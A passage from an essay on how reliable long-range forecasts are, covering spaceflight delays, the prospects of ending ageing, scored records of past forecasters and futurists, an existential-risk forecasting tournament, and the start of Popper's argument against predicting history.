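Past promises give a base rate for delay. These are ten of the best-known ones, from NASA, US presidents and SpaceX.

| Promise | Made in | Promised for | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans on the Moon | 1961 | End of 1969 | July 1969 | None |
| First orbital flight of the Space Shuttle | 1972 | 1978 | April 1981 | 3 years |
| Permanently crewed space station | 1984 | 1994 | November 2000 | 6 years |
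| First flight of SpaceX's Falcon Heavy | 2011 | 2013 | February 2018 | 5 years |
| First crew on NASA's new Moon rocket | 2011 | 2021 | April 2026 | 5 years |
| Astronauts on a private US spacecraft | 2014 | 2017 | May 2020 | 3 years |
| Starship in orbit | 2019 | Early 2020 | September 2026 | 6½ years |
| Americans back on the Moon | 2004 | 2020 at the latest | Not yet | 6 years so far |
| SpaceX cargo on Mars | 2017 | 2022 | Not yet | 4 years so far |
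| SpaceX crew leaves for Mars | 2017 | 2024 | Not yet | 2 years so far |

The seven completed projects had a median delay of five years. The delay hardly depended on how far away the promised date was, so a near date in spaceflight is not much more reliable than a distant one. Musk said on 28 September 2019 that Starship might reach orbit within six months, and it reached orbit exactly seven years later. The space station, promised within ten years, was late by about the same amount.

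Adding five years to the current targets gives 2033 for NASA's landing and 2036 or 2037 for the first Starship on Mars, with people following around 2040 if the first landing works. These dates are rough because ten famous promises are not a random sample, and the three unfinished projects will push the typical delay up. Apollo, the one project that finished on time, also had far more money. NASA received more than 4% of the US federal budget at its 1960s peak, compared with less than 0.5% now. A government as committed to putting people on Mars as Kennedy was to putting them on the Moon could probably beat these dates.

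### What a settlement would need

The closest thing to a permanent Moon base is the International Space Station, where people have lived continuously since 2000. It usually has a crew of about seven and needs several supply flights a year. A Moon base could work in the same way, but its supplies would have to travel a thousand times further. It might follow the first landings within ten or twenty years if governments kept paying for it.

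Surviving without supplies from Earth is much harder. Musk has estimated that a self-sustaining city on Mars would need about a million tonnes of cargo, which would take 10,000 landings if each Starship carried 100 tonnes. If each landing also required only five tanker flights, the total would be 60,000 launches. *Satellite statistics*, the astronomer Jonathan McDowell's running count on Jonathan's Space Pages, listed 7,390 orbital launch attempts in all of history as of a 2026 update. At 2025's record rate, 60,000 launches would take about 180 years.

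Launching the cargo may be the easier part, because launch rates could rise. Finishing in fifty years would take 1,200 launches a year, less than four times the world's 2025 total, which was nearly triple the 2020 total.

Keeping people alive in a sealed habitat has gone badly on Earth. In 1991 eight people moved into Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of greenhouses in Arizona, for two years. Soil microbes used up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it, and within sixteen months the oxygen in the air had dropped from about 21% to 14%, so the managers had to pump more in. A settlement on Mars could not get oxygen delivered quickly, and would also have to make its own medicines, computer chips and spare parts.

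A settlement on Mars would also need children. Gravity there is 38% of Earth's, and nobody knows whether a child could grow up healthy in it. Finding out would take years of animal experiments, then about twenty years from the first birth.

A self-sufficient settlement is therefore unlikely before the next century, even if people reach Mars around 2040. Of the four milestones, only this one would give humanity a second home if disaster struck Earth. Someone who lists "routine spaceflight" among the transforming developments of the next few decades is combining the date of the easier milestones with the effect of the hardest one, a self-sufficient settlement.

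### What "ending ageing" could mean

Forecasts about ageing are similarly ambiguous. Average lifespans are already rising, and medicine could keep adding years without changing how people age. Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds at least one year of remaining life for each year lived. If ageing ended, the yearly risk of death would no longer rise as people got older, but people would still die unless that risk fell to zero, which no serious forecaster expects.

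Steele (2026) reports in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)* that life expectancy is rising by a couple of months per year, about a sixth of the pace needed for longevity escape velocity.

For adults in rich countries, the yearly risk of death rises by about 10% with each year of age, so it doubles roughly every seven years. A treatment that halved the risk at every age would give a person the risk of someone seven years younger and add about seven years of life. Even such a large advance would be a one-time gain. To hold one person's risk steady as they grow older, medicine would have to cut the risk at each age by about 9% every year. In the longest-lived countries, death rates among old people have typically fallen by 1 or 2% a year.

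Curing individual diseases adds less to life expectancy than one might expect, because people who survive one disease soon become vulnerable to another. Demographers have estimated that eliminating all cancer would add only about three years.

Even a complete end to ageing would leave accidents, violence and infections. Suppose everyone had a constant yearly risk of death of 1 in 2,000, roughly that of a person in their twenties in western Europe. The average life would then last 2,000 years. The median, the age that half the population reaches, comes from solving

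(1 − 1/2,000)^*T* = 0.5

which gives *T* ≈ 1,390 years. The average is higher than the median because a few people would live for an extremely long time. About 61% would reach their thousandth birthday, but fewer than 1% would reach their ten-thousandth.

The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey used to declare that the first person to live to 1,000 "is probably already alive today", according to National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026). Someone alive today could reach that age if ageing ended soon enough. But nobody can confirm the claim for about 900 years, and until then only evidence about nearer events can support it.

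### Whether people now in middle age could benefit

Gefen (2026), in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, reports that Ray Kurzweil, a 78-year-old American inventor and futurist, expects longevity escape velocity around 2032, one of the earliest dates proposed. Kurzweil thinks AI will make drug discovery as fast as computing by scanning millions of possible treatments and simulating their effects. Gefen points out that most such work is still in cell studies, animal trials or early human research, and often targets a single disease.

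In 2016 Kurzweil told Playboy that escape velocity would come around 2029, so his date has slipped by three years in ten. That is a better record than Stephen Hawking's, whose date for a complete theory of physics stayed twenty years away. But there is no evidence in the life expectancy figures that escape velocity is now less than half as far off as it was in 2016. On Kurzweil's forecast, the annual gain in life expectancy has to grow from a couple of months to twelve within six years.

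Andrew Steele, a British science writer, makes a more cautious argument than his title suggests. He points out that nobody needs a cure for everything at once. A child of the 1950s might have avoided polio thanks to a new vaccine, taken statins for high cholesterol in the 2000s, and so lived long enough to receive a cancer treatment introduced in the 2020s. A typical person in a rich country is about 40 and can expect to live past 80, which leaves some 40 years for new treatments to appear.

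Steele's impressive recent examples include a trial in which cells grown from stem cells freed 10 of 12 people with type 1 diabetes from insulin injections, and another in which a single dose of a gene editor sharply lowered cholesterol. But both treatments target particular diseases, and the cancer estimate suggests that many such successes would together add years to life, not centuries. If the present trend continues for forty years, life expectancy will rise by about seven years. Larger gains depend on treatments that slow or reverse ageing itself.

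Recent evidence also suggests that the trend is weakening. In 2025 the demographers José Andrade, Carlo Giovanni Camarda and Héctor Pifarré i Arolas studied life expectancy in 23 rich countries. For people born from 1900 to 1938, it rose by about five and a half months per birth year. For those born from 1939 to 2000, most of whom are still alive, the demographers used several methods to forecast a rise of only two and a half to three and a half months per birth year. They forecast that no group born in this period will live to 100 on average.

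More than half of the slowdown came from trends in deaths before the age of five. Doctors and public health workers prevented most of these deaths during the twentieth century, so few remain to prevent. The forecasts extend past patterns, which a new kind of medicine could still break. But the forecasts do mean that Steele's readers can't rely on the old trend to keep them alive until such medicine arrives.

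Alex Zhavoronkov, who runs the AI drug company Insilico, is much less hopeful, although he would profit from a drug against ageing. In a September interview with the Wall Street Journal, two months before Steele's article, he called the idea that AI has brought us close to doubling lifespans "absolute nonsense". *Insilico's Co-CEO Has Big Hopes* (Negrin Ochoa, 2026) quotes him as saying that in 150 years of discovery, no drug has been clinically proved to extend life.

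Taken literally, Zhavoronkov's claim is wrong. In a Scandinavian trial of 4,444 heart patients, reported in 1994, a statin cut deaths by 30% over about five years. His claim holds if it is about people who are not ill, since no trial has shown that a drug makes them live longer by slowing ageing. He and Steele therefore disagree mainly about which evidence matters. Steele thinks a series of treatments for separate diseases could keep a person alive until something better arrives. Zhavoronkov wants a drug that works on ageing, and within about a decade he expects at most a way to lower a person's biological age.

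### The first human trial of cell reprogramming

The most ambitious approach now in human trials tries to make old cells young again. In 2006 the Japanese researcher Shinya Yamanaka found that four transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on and off, can turn an adult mouse cell into something like an embryonic stem cell. Fully resetting cells in a living body would be disastrous, because a nerve cell that becomes a stem cell stops working as a nerve cell and may form a tumour. When Spanish researchers switched on all four factors in living mice in 2013, the mice developed tumours.

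Partial reprogramming uses fewer factors or a shorter exposure. It aims to undo some of the changes that come with age while keeping the cell a nerve or skin cell. In 2020 David Sinclair's laboratory at Harvard used three of the four factors on the eyes of mice, leaving out the one most closely linked to cancer. Mice with a form of glaucoma regained some of their sight. The researchers could switch the added genes on or off by giving or withholding a common antibiotic.

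ER-100, a treatment based on this work, carries instructions for making the three factors, and a piece of viral material guides it to the right cells in the optic nerve. According to National Geographic, an ophthalmologist in Glendale, California, gave the first injection in April 2026 to a man in his early seventies with advanced glaucoma. Life Biosciences, which Sinclair co-founded, plans to give 12 glaucoma patients a single injection each and follow them for up to five years.

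This phase tests only whether ER-100 is safe. Doctors may notice changes in the patients' sight, but with 12 people they could not reliably tell a modest benefit from chance. Full results may not be ready before 2031. Sinclair chose the eye because it is enclosed and has a milder immune response than most of the body, but these differences also make it a poor guide to how the treatment would work elsewhere. Adult nerve cells rarely divide, whereas cells in the gut, skin and blood divide constantly and can turn cancerous. To treat ageing as a whole, doctors would have to deliver the factors to trillions of cells and stop the process at the right point in nearly all of them.

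A good result would still be important, as the first sign that partial reprogramming can work in a person. It would justify trials in other organs, each of which would first need its own safety phase.

### Why proof takes so long

Drug development is slow even for ordinary diseases. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, found that drugs approved between 2011 and 2020 took an average of ten and a half years to get from the first human trial to approval, and that only about 8% of drugs entering trials were approved. If ER-100 takes the average time, it will reach the market as a treatment for eye disease in late 2036, four years after Kurzweil's date for escape velocity.

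Showing that a treatment lengthens life adds a further wait, because researchers have to count deaths. The number they need depends on how well the treatment works. If *r* is the risk of death in the treated group divided by the risk in the untreated group, then a trial with two equal groups needs about

31 / (ln *r*)²

deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, at the usual 5% limit on false alarms. For a treatment that cuts the risk by a fifth, *r* is 0.8 and the trial needs about 630 deaths.

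Those deaths occur sooner if the volunteers are older. With 10,000 people aged 70, about 2% of whom would normally die each year, the trial takes around three years. With people aged 50, whose yearly risk is about 0.35%, it takes eleven years, and with people aged 30 about twenty-five. A treatment that works only when people start it young could therefore exist today and remain unproved until the 2050s. Reducing the risk of death by a fifth adds only about two years of life.

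A very powerful treatment would be much easier to prove. If it halved the risk of death in people aged 90, about 15% of whom die each year, a trial would need only 65 deaths to show the effect. With a thousand volunteers, that would take about seven months. The long wait for trial results therefore doesn't explain every failure to find a cure for ageing. If someone had a treatment that made very old people biologically decades younger, the world would know within a year or two of the first large trial.

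No trial can prove longevity escape velocity, because it is a claim about treatments that do not exist yet. A 70-year-old who gains ten years in 2035 has reached it only if the next treatment is ready before those years run out. The clearest sign would be people outliving Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at 122, the longest known lifespan. Someone who is 80 now could not do so until 2069, and someone who is 50 could not until 2099.

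### Using biological age to shorten the wait

Researchers hope to test drugs against ageing by measuring ageing directly instead of counting deaths. An ageing clock is a program trained on many people's blood or tissue to recognise chemical patterns that go with greater age or a higher risk of death. Given a new sample, it estimates a biological age, which may be above or below the person's age in years. If this estimate were reliable and a drug lowered it within months, a trial would not have to last for decades.

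Insilico has tried this with rentosertib, a drug that its AI designed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease that mostly affects older people. Garth (2026) reports in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* that the researchers measured 2,841 proteins in blood samples from 42 participants in an early trial, then applied six separately built ageing clocks to the results. All six broadly indicated a younger biological age in people who took the drug. The largest reduction was six years.

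Agreement between six clocks is better evidence than a good result from one, since clocks often disagree. But all six used the same blood samples from the same few dozen patients. Those patients also had a lung disease, which changes proteins in the blood. A drug that improved their lungs could make their blood look younger without affecting ageing elsewhere in the body, and the trial cannot rule this out. Testing rentosertib on healthy older people would help. Zhavoronkov himself thinks it would take a decade to prove that the drug acts against ageing, and only if it first wins approval for lung disease.

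Doctors have been badly wrong about a substitute measure before. In the 1980s they gave certain drugs to people who had survived a heart attack, because irregular heartbeats predicted death and the drugs suppressed them. A large American trial later found that two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate even though they suppressed the irregular heartbeats. In about ten months, 63 of 755 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

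An ageing clock could fail in the same way. It may accurately predict deaths among people who take no drug, but be wrong about a drug that changes the proteins it measures without changing the damage behind them. To rule this out, researchers need trials of several kinds of treatment that record both clock readings and deaths. They must complete these long trials before they can rely on the clock to judge the next drug.

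Fox's timeline gives 2065 as the date for treatments that halt ageing, but this date is hard to interpret. It could be the year a doctor first gives a treatment that works, or the year death statistics prove that it works, which may be decades later. Population forecasts depend on when people start living longer, but decisions about pensions, savings and retirement will mostly have to wait for the proof.

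## Checking how accurate long-range forecasts have been

Critics of detailed forecasts put the limit at "a few decades". This is a claim about accuracy, so it should rest on the record of past forecasts. The best-known statement about that record gives a much shorter limit. In *Superforecasting* (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that there was no evidence of anyone predicting politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from "the excruciatingly obvious". In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy dropped towards chance by the fifth year.

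Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked up the figures from that research and found a smaller drop in accuracy than he had expected. Tetlock had also published results for only a few ten-year forecasts and no 25-year forecasts. Too few long-range forecasts had been scored to show that they fail. "A few decades" is therefore a guess, though researchers have since tested several kinds of forecast over 10 to 50 years.

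### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Luke Muehlhauser worked for Open Philanthropy, an American foundation that wanted to know how far it could rely on its own long-range forecasts. He looked for collections of forecasts whose dates had passed, and commissioned a study of some of them. He learned little, partly because many of the forecasts were vague. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others that year expected "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, which could have meant a single vaccine against everything, which did not exist by then, or widespread vaccination against several diseases, which rich countries already had when the forecast was made.

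A version of the weather forecast that someone could score might read:

> There is a 70% probability that, by the end of 1988, the US Weather Bureau's three-day forecasts of the daily high temperature in the 20 largest American cities will miss by no more than 5°F on average over a calendar year.

This forecast includes a measurement, a deadline, a probability and the source of the records that will settle it. Nobody in 1964 could have known that the Weather Bureau would become the National Weather Service in 1970, but a careful forecaster would have added "or its successor". The scorer also needs a baseline, such as assuming that the temperature in three days will be the same as today's. If that baseline also meets the 5°F limit, the forecast was correct but easy to make.

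Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. The researchers Muehlhauser commissioned found two sources, but neither had a figure for 2000 itself. Another forecast from 1980 was that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000, which was about 3% too high. The forecasters never stated a margin of error, so it is unclear whether this forecast should count as correct.

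Few of the old forecasts came with probabilities, which makes a big difference to the score. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the most respected works of professional futurism. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reports that a later assessment judged about 45% of their forecasts accurate. Muehlhauser thinks they were 90 to 95% confident. If they gave 90% to everything, their average Brier score would be

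0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² ≈ 0.45

which is much worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by saying 50% every time. Holden Karnofsky, who was then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, is more forgiving. He thinks that Kahn and Wiener made interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of coming true, and were simply too sure of them.

Most old forecasters also had little reason to try hard, since nobody planned to check their work. Even when some did better than others, the studies could rarely show why. Muehlhauser knew of no large, varied collection of long-range forecasts without these problems, but he expected Tetlock's oldest forecasts to provide something close soon.

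### Nuclear weapons and borders after 25 years

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock collected forecasts that looked up to 25 years ahead. The last of these came due in 2022, and he and his colleagues then scored them. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. A declaration counted only if a test explosion backed it up. In 1997, 34 forecasters did the same for a slightly different list. They also judged 40 possible border changes, such as a secession from Canada or a shift in the border between Russia and Ukraine.

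Tetlock counted people as specialists if the subject was a large part of their professional work. There were 4 nuclear specialists in 1988, and 11 nuclear specialists and 9 border specialists in 1997. The others were well-educated people from different fields. The specialists were more accurate on nuclear weapons, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057 for the others. On borders, the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference small enough to be chance. As the forecast horizon lengthened, error grew 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons.

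All these scores are much better than 0.25, but most of the changes never happened, so anyone who gave low probabilities would have done well. The base rate, meaning the share of questions that ended in a change, is a tougher comparison. Over 25 years, it was 12% for nuclear weapons and 23% for borders. Someone who knew only those two percentages in advance would have scored about 0.105 on nuclear weapons and 0.174 on borders. The nuclear specialists scored 0.05 at 25 years, about half the error. On borders, forecasters scored about 0.15, only a little better than the base rate.

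The nuclear result refutes the claim that no detailed forecast can be informative 25 years ahead. The specialists expected nuclear weapons to spread slowly, and they also had a good idea of which countries would get them. In 1997 one forecaster wrote that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so nine years after the forecast. The specialists also raised fewer false alarms. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others.

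The evidence is limited, though. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers in the period, and two of them count twice because they were on both lists. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They could choose only multiples of 10%, so they had to round small risks to 0 or 10%. Zero made up 65% of their answers. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasters a fair chance.

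This choice limits what the study can show about milestones. Nuclear weapons had existed for 43 years by 1988, so the forecasters had to judge who would build them next, not whether anyone could. People forecasting AGI or a treatment for ageing have no such precedent.

### What the same forecasters expected over a century

Tetlock and colleagues also fitted a curve to the errors at 5, 10 and 25 years and extended it. On this curve, border forecasts become no better than assigning 50% to every event soon after the 50-year mark, while the nuclear specialists still do better than that after a century. But assigning 50% works badly for rare events, so a forecaster who knew only the base rate could also beat it for 100 years.

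In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the risk of a nuclear weapon being used in combat at 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, while the others said 13% and 18%. No such attack took place, so the specialists scored better. But the two groups' longer-range estimates were nearly the same, at 29% and 30% over 50 years and 40% and 42% over a century. Knowing which group was more accurate therefore doesn't help anyone choose a better estimate for 2097.

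The ranking was also fragile, since a nuclear war before 2007 would have reversed it. The specialists' Brier score on those questions would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73, and the specialists would now seem dangerously complacent. Because history happened only once, we can't tell whether they judged the risk well or were lucky.

### Economic forecasts over 10, 25 and 50 years

Economists have far more data. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested six statistical models on 136 series, each covering one of ten economic variables in one country. The variables included growth in income per person, inflation and interest rates, and most of the series ran from the 1870s to 2020.

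For each series, Lunsford and West gave a model only the data up to a past year. The first forecast for growth in income per person, for example, used data from 1871 to 1918. The model then produced a range meant to have a 68% chance of containing the variable's true average over the next 10, 25 or 50 years. They moved forward one year at a time and repeated this until the data ran out. If a model was well calibrated, about 68% of its ranges would contain the true average.

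No single model worked for every variable. An autoregressive model, which assumes that shocks fade over time, was among the best for variables that tend to return to a typical level, such as growth and inflation. A random walk, which assumes that each year's change starts from the variable's current value, was the best for variables that drift, such as interest rates. The table shows the share of forecast ranges that contained the true value in the median series, with the middle half of the series in brackets.

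| Horizon | Growth, inflation and similar (autoregressive model) | Interest rates and similar (random walk) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 70% (61–80%) | 70% (58–77%) |
| 25 years | 66% (53–78%) | 72% (39–84%) |
| 50 years | 54% (28–80%) | 78% (44–89%) |

At 10 years both models are close to the target. At 25 years they are still usable, though less reliable for any one series. At 50 years Lunsford and West consider none of the six models well calibrated. For a quarter of the growth and inflation series, no more than 28% of the 50-year ranges contained the true value.

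The period after 1918 brought mass car ownership, antibiotics, nuclear weapons and computers, as well as a depression and a world war. Simple models with no information about these events still produced reliable 25-year ranges for growth, so a new technology can transform daily life without making every forecast useless. However, the models had an easier task than a futurist, because they forecast averages over the whole period rather than the value in a particular year, and they could give wide ranges. For the drifting variables at 50 years, the random walk's range was typically twelve times as wide as that of the simplest model.

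The failure at 50 years is harder to interpret. Lunsford and West could make 53 forecasts of this length for each growth series, but each forecast period started only a year after the previous one (1919 to 1968, then 1920 to 1969, and so on), so nearly all of them cover the same events. Only two 50-year periods fit into the data without overlapping. Including many countries helps less than it seems to, because they went through the same depression and world war. The models may be bad at forecasting 50 years ahead, or they may have been tested on an unusual half-century.

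This kind of test is impossible for forecasts over centuries, because ten separate hundred-year periods would require more than a thousand years of annual statistics. Forecasters still publish very long projections. The US Social Security Administration, for example, projects the economy 75 years ahead, one and a half times the longest horizon in the test. The evidence about accuracy therefore runs out at roughly "a few decades", which isn't necessarily where forecasts stop being accurate.

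### How often past futurists were right

Nuclear proliferation and inflation have little in common with technology that doesn't exist yet. The best evidence on predictions about new technology comes from old books and essays. Karnofsky wanted to avoid picking people who are famous for having been right, so he chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who are famous for their science fiction. He hired Arb Research, a small firm, to score the predictions in their nonfiction.

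Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and marked each prediction as right, wrong, or ambiguous, which included predictions that were nearly right. It also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already known) to 5 (no trend pointed to it). The table covers predictions with a horizon of at least 30 years. Most had no date, so Arb usually assumed the same horizon as the writer's dated predictions. Karnofsky's accuracy figures leave out the ambiguous cases. The next column counts them as misses, and the last covers predictions with a difficulty of 4 or 5.

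| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or nearly right | Accuracy without ambiguous cases | Accuracy if they count as misses | Difficult predictions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky finds Asimov impressive, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein bad, and calls the overall record "fine". In Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) similarly concludes, "They weren't great, but weren't terrible either."

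Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* cites a critique of this kind of scoring by the software engineer Dan Luu. Luu scored a different group, people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and reached a much harsher conclusion. Ray Kurzweil got 4 out of 59 predictions right, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3%, and the business speaker Patrick Dixon did best with 10%. Luu could not score several others because their predictions were too vague or too far in the future.

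Part of the gap comes from sampling. None of Luu's futurists is among Arb's writers, so Clarke may have been better at prediction than Kaku. Luu thinks the weak futurists applied one big idea to every subject and knew little about the details, while people with deep technical knowledge did better. His main example is the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions right. But Yegge was mostly predicting 5 to 10 years ahead, and Luu picked him because he remembered him as accurate.

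Strict grading explains only part of the gap. Luu counts a near miss as a miss, but in the table, counting every ambiguous case as a miss lowers the three writers' accuracy by only 4 to 9 percentage points. The treatment of vague predictions probably matters more. Arb gave Asimov credit for saying that people "may well" use computers to foster human creativity. Luu would not score this, since a statement that something may happen is never wrong. He would also leave out a prediction that an existing trend will become somewhat more important. Excluding such easy successes could lower a writer's accuracy a lot.

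The two sides have also read the same data differently. Volunteers rated 105 predictions that Kurzweil had made in 1999 about 2019, on a scale from true to false. About 12% of the ratings were "true". Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction and found that only 3 of the 105 came out as true. His method is better because many volunteers skipped predictions, so a simple count gives extra weight to the ones they chose to rate.

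### One disputed prediction

How a prediction is scored can depend on how much of the surrounding text the scorer reads and how strict the rules are. In 1949, Heinlein predicted that space travel would arrive in much less than fifty years. Arb marked this as wrong, although Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth twelve years later. When a reader objected, Arb's data collector pointed to the surrounding passage, in which a couple discuss visiting an elderly aunt who has retired to the Moon. In that context, "space travel" means trips for ordinary people, who couldn't book one to the Moon by 1999 and still can't. A scorer who excludes vague statements might drop the prediction altogether.

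One such decision makes little difference: Heinlein has 60 clear results, so turning one miss into a hit would raise his accuracy by less than two percentage points. But a scorer who is consistently lenient or harsh will change the overall result. Spicer had an AI model find and score Asimov's predictions in a single newspaper article. Ten matched predictions that Arb had scored, and the model gave seven of them the same score as Arb. The model was generally harsher.

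An accuracy of 7% need not mean the predictions were worthless. If each had only a 1% chance of coming true on what people knew at the time, getting 7% right would be remarkable. Luu objects that Kurzweil's successes were mostly safe predictions, such as wide use of cochlear implants, which were already spreading, by 2019. Kurzweil's bold predictions failed, including his 2001 forecast that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year of life expectancy every year. His date for this point, called longevity escape velocity, has moved from about 2011 to about 2032, a slip of 21 years in a quarter of a century. That is a much worse record than his forecasts from the last ten years alone suggest.

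Arb rated the predictions for difficulty to try to deal with this problem. Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time even on their difficult predictions, which would be hard to achieve by guessing. But the ratings are less reliable because Arb's scorers already knew what had happened since 1964 when they judged how surprising a prediction had been at the time. Someone who reads a bold technological prediction for fifty years ahead should start by giving it well under a 50% chance of coming true, and a lower chance still if the forecaster has one favourite explanation for everything.

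### Forecasts for 2100 that nobody can score yet

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, ran a four-month tournament to estimate existential risks, meaning threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters took part. Superforecasters are generalists who have done exceptionally well in earlier tournaments, usually on questions about the next year or two. The organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate.

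Months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind, although the participants were well informed and had a financial reason to listen. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about 1%, and the median expert put it at about 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the gap was proportionally wider, at roughly 0.4% and 3%. At least one group must therefore be badly calibrated about 2100, and nobody will know which for decades.

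The institute hoped that short-range questions would help to identify it. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups had underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, for Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1. Both groups had also been too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000.

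Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and assuming that the current trend would continue, partly because many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no clear sign that it beat assuming the trend would continue.

The participants' accuracy had almost no connection with their views about 2100. The most accurate quarter were not noticeably more or less worried than the rest. Tetlock's nuclear specialists were better over 25 years but no different over 100. Good short-range forecasters may still be better at long-range forecasting, but so far no one can use their record to decide whose estimate to believe.

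More questions can be checked in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. In 2022 superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Many AI insiders now expect some form of AGI before 2030, so the result should show clearly whether they or the 2022 forecasters were more accurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also tried to find such questions deliberately, by bringing together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups then worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Those answers can't be used to score a forecast about 2100, but people who have committed in advance to what they would count as evidence will find it harder to explain away a surprise.

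David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt discuss the general problem in their chapter "What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?". *Bridging Data and Humanity*, an essay written in response, summarises the main difficulties they identify as nonlinear dynamics and incomplete data. In a nonlinear system, a small initial difference can grow into a large one. This would explain why error increases as forecasts look further ahead, but not why it grew so much faster for borders than for nuclear weapons. The rate at which accuracy declines has to be measured for each subject. Missing data are the greater obstacle, because nobody can score a new forecast for the year 2100 until then.

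### The suspicion that every generation feels special

Some sceptics doubt long-range forecasts without waiting for data on their accuracy. In 2024 the essayist Freddie deBoer argued that people have a strong urge to think that they live at a turning point, and should correct for it. He supposed that humans will exist for 300,000 years in total, past and future. A 100-year life covers 1/3,000 of that, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the most important period fell within it. Past generations that expected an imminent transformation were mostly wrong, and there is no obvious reason to trust the present generation's expectations more.

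This is a reasonable warning about bias, but the calculation is weaker because it treats every century as equally likely to matter. Most of those 300,000 years had very few people and almost no new technology. Demographers estimate that about 117 billion people have ever been born, and more than 8 billion of them, about 7%, are alive now. If important discoveries depend on how many people are looking for them, the present has a far better chance than one in 3,000. The calculation is also only a starting estimate. Direct evidence, such as measurements of what AI systems can do, should be able to outweigh it.

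If deBoer is right, though, the case against detailed forecasts loses its first premise, that several transforming developments are near.

Karnofsky has argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, which is the kind of claim deBoer distrusts. Karnofsky had already answered this suspicion in a 2021 essay, *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*. If people or their machines ever spread through the galaxy, their civilisation could last for billions of years, and everyone alive today would belong to a tiny group at the very beginning. A sceptic who rejects this conclusion has to believe that humanity will never spread, because it dies out or something holds it back, which is also a bold claim about the future. Karnofsky says that no view makes the present ordinary, so the strangeness of a forecast is not a good reason to reject it.

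Karnofsky's argument is a good answer to anyone who dismisses every dramatic forecast, but it does not support any particular date. It works just as well if humanity starts to spread in the year 3000 instead of 2100, because nine centuries is a tiny fraction of the life of a civilisation that lasts for billions of years. A delay that long would still make a forecast about 2096 badly wrong.

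## Testing the argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

The record of past forecasts shows only how well people have done so far. The philosopher Karl Popper believed that predicting the course of history is logically impossible, whatever the record shows. If he was right, Tetlock's nuclear specialists either were lucky over 25 years or were forecasting something his argument does not cover.

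### Popper's five steps

Popper grew up in Vienna and was briefly a communist. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked what he called historicism, the belief that social scientists can predict history by discovering its laws, patterns or trends. Marx's forecast that capitalism must give way to socialism was a leading example. Popper gave his argument in the preface, and a blog essay, *Can we predict the future course of history?*, goes through its five steps:

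1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of history can support predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore historicists have the wrong aim, and historicism collapses.

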